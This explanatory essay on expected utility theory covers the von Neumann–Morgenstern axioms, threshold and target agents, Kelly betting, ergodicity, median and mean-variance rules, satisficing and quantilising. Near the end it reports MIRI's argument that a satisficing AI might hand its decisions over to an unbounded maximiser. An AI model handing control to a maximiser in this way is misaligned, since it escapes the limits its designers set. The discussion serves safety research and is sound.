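*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) lists the preference for a higher chance of the best outcome as an axiom, called monotonicity, and uses it in the last step of its proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The earlier steps require another axiom to replace lotteries with their best-or-worst matches. Here, the assumption that preferences are EU-determined is enough to justify the replacement.

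The proof requires the agent to strictly prefer a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one. An agent that accepts anything with an expected utility of at least 3 never prefers the lower chance, but it is indifferent between a 40% chance and a 70% chance, so the proof does not apply to it.

Many rivals of expected utility theory keep monotonicity and give up independence. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki 2026) describes one that Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, in which an agent's utility is linear in the size of the prize but the agent distorts the probabilities. Suppose the agent squares the chance of winning more than any given amount, and the prizes are $0, $4 and $10. It values a sure $4 at 4, and a 40% chance of $10 at 0.16 × 10 = 1.6. It always prefers to have probability moved from a smaller prize to a larger one, yet no utility function makes it an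 expected utility maximiser. Its preferences therefore cannot be EU-determined either. Whatever utilities one assigns to the prizes, the agent will prefer some lottery to another with the same expected utility.

### Aiming for a level or clearing a threshold

An agent that prefers expected utilities as close as possible to 5 ranks A, which has an expected utility of 4, above C, which has 7. Mixing each equally with the worst outcome, which has a utility of 0, gives expected utilities of 2 for A's mixture and 3.5 for C's, so the agent now prefers C's mixture. This reversal violates independence.

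The agent also violates monotonicity. Among lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, it most prefers an even chance of each, so it would turn down an offer to raise the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%. It is also indifferent between getting the best outcome for sure and getting the worst for sure, since the utility of each is 5 away from its target. If it satisfied independence, this indifference would extend to all lotteries.

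If the target is 10 or more, a higher expected utility is always closer to it, so the agent ranks all lotteries as a maximiser of u does. If the target is 0 or less, the agent ranks them as a minimiser of u does. Only a target strictly between the lowest and highest utilities puts the agent outside expected utility theory.

A threshold fails in a different way. If the agent divides lotteries into those with an expected utility of at least 3 and the rest, it ranks A and C equally. Mixing each equally with the worst outcome again gives 2 and 3.5, so only C's mixture reaches the threshold and the agent prefers it. The agent whose score stops rising at 6 fails the same test. It ranks C equally with the sure best outcome, but after each is mixed equally with the worst, the expected utilities are 3.5 and 5 and the agent prefers the second. These results apply to a threshold used to rank options.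 An agent could also use one only to choose from a menu, without being indifferent between the options that qualify.

### When only some options are in view

All of these failures depend on the agent ranking enough lotteries. On A, B and C alone, the agent that aims for 5 has the same preferences, A ~ B ≻ C, as an expected utility maximiser that assigns utility 1 to the worst outcome, 0.6 to the middle outcome and 0 to the best. With these utilities, A has an expected utility of 0.6, B has 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and C has 0.3.

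These utilities are a rescaled version of −u, so on these three options the agent looks like a minimiser of u. On A, B and D it looks like a maximiser of u, because none of their expected utilities exceeds the target of 5, so a higher expected utility is always closer to the target.

No utility function fits the ranking of all four options. B, C and D never yield the middle outcome and differ only in their chance of the best outcome, which is 40% for B, 70% for C and 20% for D. As that chance rises, an expected utility maximiser's evaluation must rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. The agent that aims for 5 ranks B above both C and D, which a maximiser cannot do because B's chance lies between the other two.

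The threshold agent's preferences can also match a maximiser's if the set of options is small enough. On A, C and D its preferences are A ~ C ≻ D, which fit utilities of 0, 7 and 10 for the three outcomes. No utility function fits once B is added. B and C differ only in their chances of the best and worst outcomes, so a maximiser would be indifferent between them only if those two outcomes had the same utility. It would then have to be indifferent between C and D as well, but the threshold agent prefers C.

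#### A general test

Lim and Strzalecki explain Peter Fishburn's 1975 test, which works for any finite list of strict preferences between lotteries. For each preference, the test subtracts each outcome's probability in the less preferred lottery from its probability in the more preferred one, giving a list of differences. Some utility function fits all the preferences if and only if no weighted average of these lists consists entirely of zeros. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

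For the agent that aims for 5, we can list each option's chances of the worst, middle and best outcomes, in that order, and subtract the rejected option's list from the preferred option's. Its preference for B over C gives (0.3, 0, −0.3), and its preference for B over D gives (−0.2, 0, 0.2). Adding 40% of the first result to 60% of the second gives (0, 0, 0), so no utility function fits these preferences. Allais's case fails the same test. If the outcomes are ordered as nothing, $2,400 and $2,500, the preference for the sure $2,400 gives (−0.01, 0.34, −0.33) and the preference for the 33% chance of $2,500 gives (0.01, −0.34, 0.33). The average of the two is (0, 0, 0).

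If the average is zero, no utility function fits the preferences. If one did, then for every preference, multiplying each difference by the utility of its outcome and adding the results would give a positive number. The same calculation on any weighted average of these lists of differences would also give a positive number, but on a list of zeros it gives zero.

Conversely, suppose no average is zero. Treat the lists as points in space, and let the utilities be the entries of the average closest to zero. If these utilities reversed a preference or made it a tie, putting slightly more weight on that preference would give an average even closer to zero. No such average exists, so the utilities fit every preference.

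This version of the test does not cover indifference. A more general theorem in Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) covers a mixture of strict preferences and ties. A tie also contributes a list of differences, but its weight may be negative. No utility function fits if some weighted sum of the lists is zero, with a positive weight on at least one strict preference. For the threshold agent, the tie between B and C gives (0.3, 0, −0.3) and the preference for B over D gives (−0.2, 0, 0.2). Two thirds of the first list plus the second is zero, so again no utility function fits these preferences.

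#### Checking the axioms on limited data

Lim and Strzalecki show that checking the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms against the observed choices can miss violations, because an axiom about mixtures cannot be tested when the relevant mixtures are not among the options. Suppose an observer sees only that an agent chooses B over C and B over D. To connect these choices directly through independence, one would have to mix B with a third lottery to get D, and mix C with the same lottery in the same proportion to get B. That lottery would need a −20% chance of the best outcome, so it does not exist. The choices contradict the axiom only together with further comparisons that the observer has not seen.

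Their stronger axiom closes this gap. If the differences in probability between one pair of lotteries are a positive multiple of those between another pair, the agent must have the same preference in both. The change from B to D is two thirds of the change from C to B, so an agent that prefers B to C must prefer D to B. Longer lists of choices require an extended axiom that combines several comparisons, but never more than there are outcomes. With three outcomes, for example, if no utility function fits an agent's choices, then there are three or fewer of those choices that no utility function fits together.

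In practice, it is easier to look for the utility function than to check the extended axiom. A computer can search for the function by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses this method to find which strict rankings of a finite set of lotteries are compatible with expected utility. Checking the axiom by brute force would mean going through every order of the choices and both directions of each, which comes to about 3.7 billion arrangements for ten choices.

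Random errors make it harder to tell from real choices whether an agent maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent's utility equals the size of the prize. An 80% chance of 4 beats a sure 3 by 0.20 in expected utility, while a 20% chance of 4 beats a 25% chance of 3 by only 0.05. Errors will reverse the second choice more often because the gap is smaller, although independence requires the same preference in both. Lim and Strzalecki suggest replacing the 80% chance of 4 with a lottery that yields 4 with probability 20%, 3 with probability 75% and nothing otherwise. This lottery differs from the sure 3 in the same way that the 20% chance of 4 differs from the 25% chance of 3, so the gap is 0.05 in both cases. A maximiser with errors of this kind would choose the lottery with the chance of 4 equally often in both comparisons, and unequal frequencies would be evidence of a departure from expected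 utility.

The options offered can also make any test worthless. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes in every lottery at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 some utility function fits the participant's choices, whatever they are. Each lottery has prizes that appear nowhere else, so their utilities can always be set to explain every choice. An agent that aimed for a middling expected utility or chose by tossing a coin would therefore pass the test.

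The largest collection of choices between lotteries, choices13k, follows a design of this sort. Lim and Strzalecki looked at the option that each of its 4,741 participants chose more often in each pair, and found no violations of expected utility. They could detect violations only after adding the requirement that a larger prize has a higher utility. Of the 2,035 participants whose questions allowed a violation of this stronger hypothesis, 414 violated it.

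## Other objectives that amount to maximising a different expected utility

The investor who maximised the expected square root of her winnings was an expected utility maximiser, even though she did not maximise expected dollars. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a goal, or the speed at which its wealth grows, may also be maximising the expectation of some utility function, even though its objective does not mention utility. We can usually tell from the formula for the objective.

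### The chance of reaching a target

Suppose an agent cares only about getting an outcome at least as good as the middle one. It ranks options by their chance of success, which is 100% for A, 70% for C, 40% for B and 20% for D. This chance is the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to the middle and best outcomes and 0 to the worst. The agent therefore maximises expected utility, but with this function rather than the original one, under which A and B tie.

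The threshold of 3 in the last section also separates the worst outcome (0) from the other two (4 and 10), yet no utility function fitted that agent's preferences. This is because the agent averages over the outcomes before comparing the result with the threshold. A rule that compares each outcome with the threshold and then averages the results is an expected utility rule.

The agent may not know its target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that a government contractor often has exact specifications to meet, while a commercial firm has to guess what its customers require. Let T be the uncertain target and X the outcome of an option. If T is independent of X, then

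P(X meets T) = Σ p(x) × P(T ≤ x)

As a function of x, the last factor is the distribution function of the target. It assigns each outcome a number that does not depend on the lottery, so it is a utility function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) derived this result for lotteries in *Expected Utility without Utility*, and Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to Savage's acts.

For example, suppose the target is the middle outcome with probability 40% and the best outcome with probability 60%. The worst outcome never meets the target, the middle outcome meets it 40% of the time and the best outcome always meets it. The chance of meeting the target is then 40% for A, 40% for B, 70% for C and 20% for D. These are the original expected utilities divided by 10, so maximising this chance gives the same preferences as maximising the expected value of u.

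Conversely, with finitely many outcomes, one can rescale any utility function that isn't constant to run from 0 to 1 and treat it as the distribution function of an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that if an agent satisfies Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from its preferences whether it maximises expected utility or the chance of meeting such a target. With infinitely many outcomes, this rescaling works only if the utility function is bounded. The logarithm of wealth, for instance, has no upper or lower limit, so it can be rescaled this way only over a limited range of wealth.

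Targets also provide a different explanation of attitudes to risk. Economists usually attribute caution about money to a concave utility function, which flattens as the amount grows. A concave distribution function means that low targets are more likely than high ones, so Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe the cautious agent as one with a pessimistic benchmark. If the likeliest targets are close to the agent's current wealth, the function is S-shaped, and the agent avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses, a pattern psychologists have often reported. Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that they find none of their interpretations of the benchmark completely convincing. Because the two models predict the same choices, observing an agent's choices cannot show which is right.

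#### Targets that depend on the option

If the target and the outcome are correlated, the formula above no longer holds. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two stock portfolios and an uncertain rate of inflation. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and an investor needs a return of 5% if inflation is high and 2% if it is low. The first portfolio returns 6% under high inflation and 2% under low inflation, and the second returns 2% under high inflation and 6% under low inflation. The first always meets the target, while the second meets it half the time. But each portfolio has an even chance of returning 6% or 2%, so both have the same expected utility under any utility function of the return.

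Describing the outcomes by their real returns solves the problem here. If high inflation is 4% and low inflation is 1%, the investor needs a real return of about 1% in either case. The first portfolio has a real return of 2% under high inflation and 1% under low inflation, and the second has −2% and 5%. Because the target no longer varies with inflation, the chance of meeting it is the expected value of a function that assigns 1 to real returns of at least 1% and 0 to the rest. Alternatively, utility can depend on the state as well as the return, so that 6% under high inflation and 6% under low inflation count as different outcomes.

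No such redescription works for an agent whose target depends on the whole lottery. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use agents of this kind to reinterpret a theory of Mark Machina's in which, on their reading, the agent sets a lower target when the lottery is better. This can produce Allais's pattern. Suppose the target is either $2,400 or $2,500. For the two better lotteries, in Allais's first choice, the agent puts the chance of the lower target at 99%. The sure $2,400 then meets the target 99% of the time, and the gamble meets it with probability 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.99, or 98.3%. For the two poorer lotteries, in the second choice, the agent puts the chance of the lower target at 95%. The 34% chance of $2,400 then meets the target 32.3% of the time, less often than the 33% chance of $2,500. The agent therefore picks the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second, as many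 people do, and no single utility function fits both choices.

### The growth of wealth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even odds. Let q be the chance that a tip is right, and suppose the gambler stakes the same fraction f of his wealth each time. After N bets, of which he wins W, his wealth has grown by a factor of

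(1+f)^W × (1−f)^(N−W)

The logarithm of this factor, divided by N, is his average growth per bet. As N increases, the share of bets that he wins approaches q, so with probability 1 his growth approaches

G(f) = q × log(1+f) + (1−q) × log(1−f)

The long-run growth rate of a bettor's wealth equals the expected change in the logarithm of his wealth from a single bet, so ranking stakes by long-run growth is the same as ranking them by expected log wealth.

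The slope of G, q/(1+f) − (1−q)/(1−f), is zero at the best stake, f = 2q − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of his wealth. G is then 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020, so his wealth grows by about 2% per bet.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | total loss |

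A gambler who stakes everything on every bet has the highest expected wealth. After 20 bets, his expected wealth is 38 times his starting wealth, but he has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left.

The logarithm appears in Kelly's analysis because the gambler reinvests his winnings, so his gains multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. Kelly insisted that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest, his gains add up instead, and he should maximise expected money. The goal of getting ahead in the long run therefore corresponds to a logarithmic utility function when he reinvests and a linear one when he can't.

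The equivalence with log utility also holds for a finite series of bets. Ferguson proves in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* that an agent maximising the expected logarithm of its final wealth uses the same stake, 2q − 1, however many bets remain. The proof works backwards from the last bet. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of wealth before that bet plus the bet's contribution. The last stake affects only this contribution, so the agent chooses it as if this were the only bet. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier bet in turn, even if q changes from bet to bet.

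An agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth stakes the same amounts as one that maximises expected log wealth, but the two can make different choices elsewhere. For example, a gift of $100 before the first bet has no effect on the long-run growth rate, so an agent that cared only about that rate would be indifferent to the gift. An agent that maximised expected log wealth at any fixed date would accept it.

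#### Why not everyone should bet this way

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades objecting to the use of Kelly's rule as general advice. The best stake depends on the agent's utility function. With even odds and a 60% chance of winning, an agent whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, stakes about 10%, half of Kelly's figure, while one with linear utility stakes everything. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), Samuelson granted that as the number of plays grows, the log maximiser becomes almost certain to "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he did not regard this as a reason to change his tastes.

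His position is consistent because expected utility depends on how bad the rare failures are, not only on the probability of finishing ahead. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule but accepts this point. He reports a simulation in which an investor with $1,000 made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was about $17,000, 166 runs ended above $100,000, and the worst ended at $18. When the investor halved every stake, the worst run ended at $145, but only one run ended above $100,000.

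#### The dispute over ergodicity

A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one individual equals its expected value. Wealth that grows by multiplication is not ergodic, as Peters (2019) illustrates in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* with a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run the player loses about 5% per toss.

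Peters argues that economists mistakenly used expected values when they should have studied what happens to a person over time. In his "ergodicity economics", people maximise the growth rate of their wealth, and the way their wealth changes determines which utility function they seem to have. The function is linear if gains add and logarithmic if they multiply, so the same person can seem more willing to take risks in one environment than in another. He objects that expected utility theory assumes people can share their winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes.

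Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that the theory makes no such assumption. It applies to a single choice by a single person, and the famous arguments for it do not involve averages over time or over people. They are clearly right on this point, since none of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms refers to time. The coin toss is a problem for maximising expected money, but by Peters's own calculation an agent with logarithmic utility turns it down.

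Doctor and colleagues also argue that growth is a poor guide even when gains multiply. Suppose someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves her with a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 with probability 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. The second has a far lower average growth rate, because the tiny chance of disaster dominates the expected logarithm of her wealth. Yet more than 99.9% of the time it leaves her with $10 million, and almost anyone would choose it. The example counts equally against log utility, which also favours the first process. It does not contradict Kelly's theorem, because the second process would ruin nearly everyone over enough rounds, though not over three.

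The two sides also disagree about an experiment by neuroscientists in Copenhagen. Each participant received about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles for fixed dollar amounts and another 312 between gambles for fixed proportions of their wealth. People were more cautious with proportions, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters played out only ten randomly chosen rounds from each set and paid only the final total. Because nobody received the intermediate sums, they argue, it was a mistake to fit a utility function to each choice separately. Participants may also have been more cautious because multiplied gains are harder to judge. The difference in behaviour remains, but these objections make it weak evidence for any particular explanation.

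Critics and defenders of ergodicity economics still disagree. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complained that the approach had produced few testable predictions and had no answer to ordinary problems such as how much to save for retirement. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, called it traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argued that such approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, answered that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding, and that their theory makes different and sometimes better predictions in the laboratory. Ford and Kay, in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, maintain that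 their criticism is unanswered.

Recent work on the programme includes a textbook by Peters and Alexander Adamou (June 2025), which the Santa Fe Institute describes as the first in the field, and *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), which applies the theory to games. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a standard learning algorithm on a version of the coin toss in which the agent chooses its stake. The algorithm learned policies that were less harmful than always staking everything, but the agent still ended with less than it started with.

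Both sides agree that when gains multiply, as in the coin toss, ranking repeated gambles by growth is the same as ranking them by expected log wealth. In that setting, a growth maximiser is therefore an expected utility maximiser. But expected utility theory lets two people in the same circumstances have different utility functions, whereas growth maximisation gives them the same one and changes it when the circumstances change.

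### Certainty equivalents and variance

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. For an agent with the utility function −e^(−ax), where x is an amount of money and a is a positive number, it is

CE(X) = −(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aX)]

where E stands for the expected value. The formula looks unlike an expected utility, because it takes the logarithm of an average. But CE rises whenever the expected value of −e^(−aX) rises, so maximising one is the same as maximising the other. The number a measures caution. As it increases from near 0, the certainty equivalent of a 10% chance of $100 falls from about $10, the average payoff, towards $0, the worst payoff.

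At the limit, only the worst payoff matters and the rule becomes maximin, which is not an expected utility rule. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) propose an objective for agents with limited computing resources that likewise has averaging and worst-case planning as limiting cases. A sequence of expected utility rules can therefore approach a rule that is not an expected utility rule. Ziemba accepts a similar point from Samuelson and Robert Merton about investors with ever longer horizons.

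If the payoff has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^(−aX)] is e^(−aμ + a²σ²/2). Substituting this into the formula gives

CE(X) = μ − (a/2) × σ²

An agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance is therefore an expected utility maximiser, as long as it chooses only among normally distributed payoffs. Ortega and colleagues also point out that an expected utility maximiser ignores the variance of its utility. The two claims are compatible because the variance here is that of money, which matters because utility is not linear in money.

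When payoffs are not normally distributed, the rule can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a = 0.04, so that the agent subtracts 0.02 times the variance from the mean. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $100 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 100², or 900, so its score is 10 − 18 = −8. The agent therefore prefers $0 for sure, even though the ticket cannot lose money and its certainty equivalent under the exponential utility function is about $2.58. Because the rule uses only the mean and variance, a normal payoff with the same mean and variance also scores −8, but that payoff loses money 37% of the time, so turning it down is reasonable.

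No other utility function fits the rule either. A chance p of winning $100 has a score of

100p − 0.02 × 100² × p(1−p) = 200p² − 100p

As p rises from 0, the score falls to −12.5 at p = 25%, returns to 0 at 50% and reaches 100 at certainty. No expected utility could fall and then rise like this. The variance causes this pattern because it equals the expected square of the payoff minus the square of the expected payoff. The first term is an ordinary expectation, but the second multiplies probabilities by each other.

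A similar formula holds for some investments whose payoffs are not normal. Toda considers an investor who keeps a fraction θ of her wealth in a risky fund and the rest in a safe one. The risky fund has an expected return of μ a year and a volatility of σ, and the safe fund returns r. With continuous rebalancing and a standard model of prices, the logarithm of her final wealth has a normal distribution. If her utility function is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures her aversion to risk, maximising its expectation is equivalent to maximising

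r + (μ − r)θ − ½γσ²θ²

The best θ is (μ − r)/(γσ²). When γ is 1, the corresponding utility function is the logarithm and the formula gives the growth-maximising portfolio. If μ is 7%, r is 2% and σ is 20%, an investor with γ = 1 would put 125% of her wealth in the risky fund, borrowing the extra 25%. With γ = 5 she would put in 25%.

### The median

The median of a lottery is the payoff for which the agent has at least a 50% chance of getting that much or more, and at least a 50% chance of getting that much or less. An agent that ranks lotteries by their medians prefers a 51% chance of $5, with nothing otherwise, to $4 for sure, because the medians are $5 and $4. If each option then has a 20% chance of being cancelled, leaving the agent with nothing, the first becomes a 40.8% chance of $5, whose median is $0, and the second becomes an 80% chance of $4, whose median is still $4, so the agent's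 preference reverses.

This violates independence, so no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. With u($0) set to 0, the first preference requires 0.51u($5) to be greater than u($4). The second requires 0.408u($5) to be less than 0.8u($4). Dividing both sides by 0.8 makes 0.51u($5) less than u($4), which contradicts the first requirement.

Like the mean-variance rule, maximising the median can be equivalent to maximising an expected utility on a limited set of options. The median of a normal payoff equals its mean, so an agent who maximises the median among normal payoffs also maximises expected money. If the logarithm of wealth is normal instead, the logarithm of median wealth equals expected log wealth, so the agent maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility function.

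Ethier (2004) proved that Kelly's system of betting maximises the gambler's median fortune under more general conditions than an earlier result required. The stake that maximises the median can depend on the number of bets. If the gambler with a 60% chance of winning bets only once, staking everything gives the highest median, because a win is more likely than a loss. Over five bets, the median number of wins is three, so staking a fixed fraction f of wealth on each bet gives a median wealth of (1+f)³(1−f)² times the starting amount. This is largest at f = 20%, which is Kelly's stake.

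### Linearity in the probabilities

All these cases turn on one condition. A score V ranks all lotteries as some expected utility does if and only if it has the form

V(X) = h(Σ p(o) × u(o))

where h is strictly increasing and u(o) is the same number whichever lottery contains the outcome. The sum is linear in the probabilities, meaning that it averages out over mixtures. The condition restates the earlier result that the scores representing a maximiser's preferences are its expected utility and the increasing transformations of it.

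| Objective | Quantity linear in the probabilities | Increasing function h |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting an independent target | the chance itself | not needed |
| Long-run growth factor per bet, with reinvestment | expected log of the growth factor | e^y |
| Exponential certainty equivalent | expected value of −e^(−aX) | −(1/a) × ln(−y) |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | none | – |
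| Median | none | – |

Maximising the chance of reaching a target does not amount to maximising an expected utility if the target depends on the lottery, because u(o) then changes from one lottery to the next. This is true even though the chance of success still looks like a weighted sum.

If V has the required form, any mixture of two options with the same score must also have that score. The mean-variance agent fails this test. It gives a score of 0 both to $0 for sure and to an even chance of $100, but an even mixture of the two is a 25% chance of $100, which scores −12.5. The median passes, since any mixture of two lotteries with a median of 5 also has a median of 5. But it fails a second test, which requires two options with the same score to remain equal when each is mixed with a third option in the same proportion. A 51% chance of $5 and a sure $5 have the same median, but if each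 is replaced by nothing with 20% probability, the medians become 0 and 5.

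## Thresholds, quantiles and random choice

Options can be ranked by their median or long-run growth rate, even when no expected utility maximiser would rank them that way. Some agents, however, only make choices from menus, without giving a ranking. For example, an agent might accept any option with an expected utility of at least 3, or pick good options more often than poor ones. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to rankings, so we have to find out whether any ranking fits such an agent's choices before asking whether it maximises expected utility.

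### When choices fit a ranking

Call an option acceptable on a menu if the agent might choose it from that menu. Two conditions, usually known by the letters that Amartya Sen used, connect what is acceptable on different menus:

- Contraction consistency (α): an option that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when other options leave the menu.
- Expansion consistency (β): if two options are acceptable on a menu and more options join it, either both stay acceptable or neither does.

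If an agent finds something acceptable on every menu and satisfies both conditions, then some complete and transitive ranking fits its choices, meaning that it always chooses from the highest-ranked options on the menu. *Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) notes that the converse also holds.

To see why, say that the agent finds X at least as good as Y if X is acceptable when only X and Y are on the menu. The ranking is complete because at least one of the two is acceptable. To show that it is transitive, suppose X is at least as good as Y, Y is at least as good as Z, and the agent is offered all three. If Y is acceptable among the three, then by α it is acceptable against X alone. Both X and Y are acceptable on that smaller menu, so X is acceptable among the three by β. If Z is acceptable among the three, the same argument makes Y acceptable, and therefore X. So X is acceptable among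 the three in every case, and by α it is acceptable against Z alone. Similar reasoning shows that the acceptable options on a longer menu are exactly the ones at the top of the ranking.

The proof compares menus of different sizes. If an agent faced only menus of three options, it could always choose the second best without violating either condition.

#### A fixed threshold

Suppose an agent accepts every option with an expected utility of at least 3, or accepts everything if no option reaches 3. Its choices satisfy α and β. They fit a two-level ranking with A, B and C tied above D.

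The ranking depends on what the agent does when no option reaches the threshold. If it takes the best option available, it ranks options by their expected utility or 3, whichever is lower, so it still cares about differences below 3. Neither ranking satisfies independence, as the results on thresholds and capped scores showed, so neither agent maximises expected utility. An agent that falls back on the best available option does maximise expected utility if its threshold is 10 or more, because only the best outcome for certain could reach it.

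#### Close to the best

Suppose an agent accepts anything within 1 of the best expected utility on the menu. Offered options worth 4 and 4.8, it accepts both. Adding an option worth 5.6 raises the cut-off to 4.6, so the agent accepts 4.8 and 5.6 but not 4. This violates β, because 4 and 4.8 were both acceptable before and now only 4.8 is.

The agent does satisfy α, since removing options can only lower the cut-off. It also satisfies a weaker expansion condition called γ, which says that an option acceptable on each of two menus is acceptable when they are combined. According to *Extending rational choice behavior*, α and γ together guarantee that the agent's choices follow from its comparisons of pairs, but not that those comparisons are transitive. This agent's comparisons are not transitive, because it is indifferent between 4 and 4.8 and between 4.8 and 5.6 but prefers 5.6 to 4. No assignment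 of one number to each option can represent these comparisons as a ranking with ties, so no expected utility function can either.

#### The second best and the median

An agent that chooses the option with the second-highest expected utility violates α. From options with expected utilities 4, 5 and 6, it chooses 5, but when 6 is removed it chooses 4, so no ranking of the options fits its choices.

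Moderation can have the same effect as the politeness of Sen's dinner guest. Xu (2007) considers someone whose norm is to take the median option. This person takes the option worth 6 from a menu of options worth 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, but takes the one worth 5 if those worth 7 and 8 are removed.

An economist can restore a ranking by including the menu in the description of the outcome, so that "6, when it was the median" differs from "6, when it was the largest". Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, object that this represents an agent as maximising something when it does not. They prefer to describe the agent directly, by a function that takes the whole decision problem and returns the outcomes the agent regards as good. Maximising is one such function and taking the second best is another, so an agent that takes the second best need not be described as a maximiser.

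### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option. They have limited information and limited ability to process it, so they settle for an option that is good enough by some standard, which Simon called satisficing.

Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, defines a satisficer as an agent that accepts every option whose utility reaches a threshold, which may differ from menu to menu but never exceeds the best utility available. A maximiser is a satisficer with the highest possible threshold, and an agent that accepts anything within 1 of the best utility is also a satisficer. An agent that takes the second best is not, because it turns down an option with utility 6 while accepting one with utility 5.

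This definition doesn't explain why a threshold would be high on one menu and low on another. Tyson's explanation is that longer menus make it harder to notice which options are better. In his example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Faced with all four, the agent notices only that 0 is worse than the others, and accepts 1, 2 and 3. When 0 is removed, the agent sees that 3 is best and accepts only 3. This violates α, because 1 and 2 are acceptable on the longer menu but not on the shorter one.

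Tyson therefore gives up α and keeps a strong form of expansion consistency, which requires an agent that distinguishes two options on a long menu to distinguish them on any shorter menu that includes both. This rules out the agent that accepts anything within 1 of the best. That agent accepts both options on the menu of 4 and 4.8, but when 5.6 is added it rejects 4 and still accepts 4.8, although a longer menu should make distinctions harder.

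A satisficer in this sense differs from a maximiser with a capped utility function. Suppose the utilities in the running example are capped at 3, so the worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 3. The expected utilities become 3 for A, 1.2 for B, 2.1 for C and 0.6 for D, so a maximiser chooses A. A satisficer that accepts any option with an original expected utility of at least 3 treats A, B and C as equally acceptable.

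#### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

Some AI researchers have considered satisficing as a way to build systems that pursue a goal without going to extremes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described an obvious objection in *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

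Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 3 can choose A, B, C or D, or hand the decision over to a maximiser, which lowers expected utility by 0.1. The maximiser would take C, which has an expected utility of 7, so handing over has an expected utility of 6.9, well above the threshold. If the satisficer picks at random among its four acceptable options (A, B, C and handing over), it hands over 25% of the time. If it faces the same decision ten times and can't take back control, it has about a 6% chance of still making its own choices at the end. A maximiser has no reason to turn itself into a satisficer, because its expected utility would fall from 7 to 5, the average of A, B and C.

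The argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, not that it would prefer to become one. The agent is indifferent between handing over and taking A, so its choice depends on how it picks among acceptable options, which the threshold does not specify. A satisficer that took the most ordinary acceptable option would keep making its own choices. Taylor's proposal, quantilising, builds this kind of preference for ordinary options into the rule.

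### Quantilising

A quantiliser draws from the top fraction q of its default distribution, ranked by expected utility. It follows the default when q = 1, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser of expected utility over the options that the default includes.

The rule can be derived from expected utility maximisation by adding one constraint. Let D(x) be the default probability of option x and P(x) the probability with which the agent chooses it. The agent maximises

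Σ P(x) × EU(x), subject to P(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every x

If some option is below its cap while a worse option has a positive probability, the agent can raise its expected utility by moving probability from the worse option to the better one. So it has to give the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as drawing from the top fraction q.

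With a uniform default over the four options and q = 0.5, each option has a default probability of 25%, so its cap is 50%. C gets the full 50%, A and B together get the other 50%, and D gets none. The expected utility is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5, compared with 4.25 under the default and 7 for a maximiser.

Any division of the remaining 50% between A and B would also give 5.5, so the constrained maximisation doesn't determine which one to use. Turner and Tadepalli divide the 50% in proportion to the default, which gives A and B 25% each.

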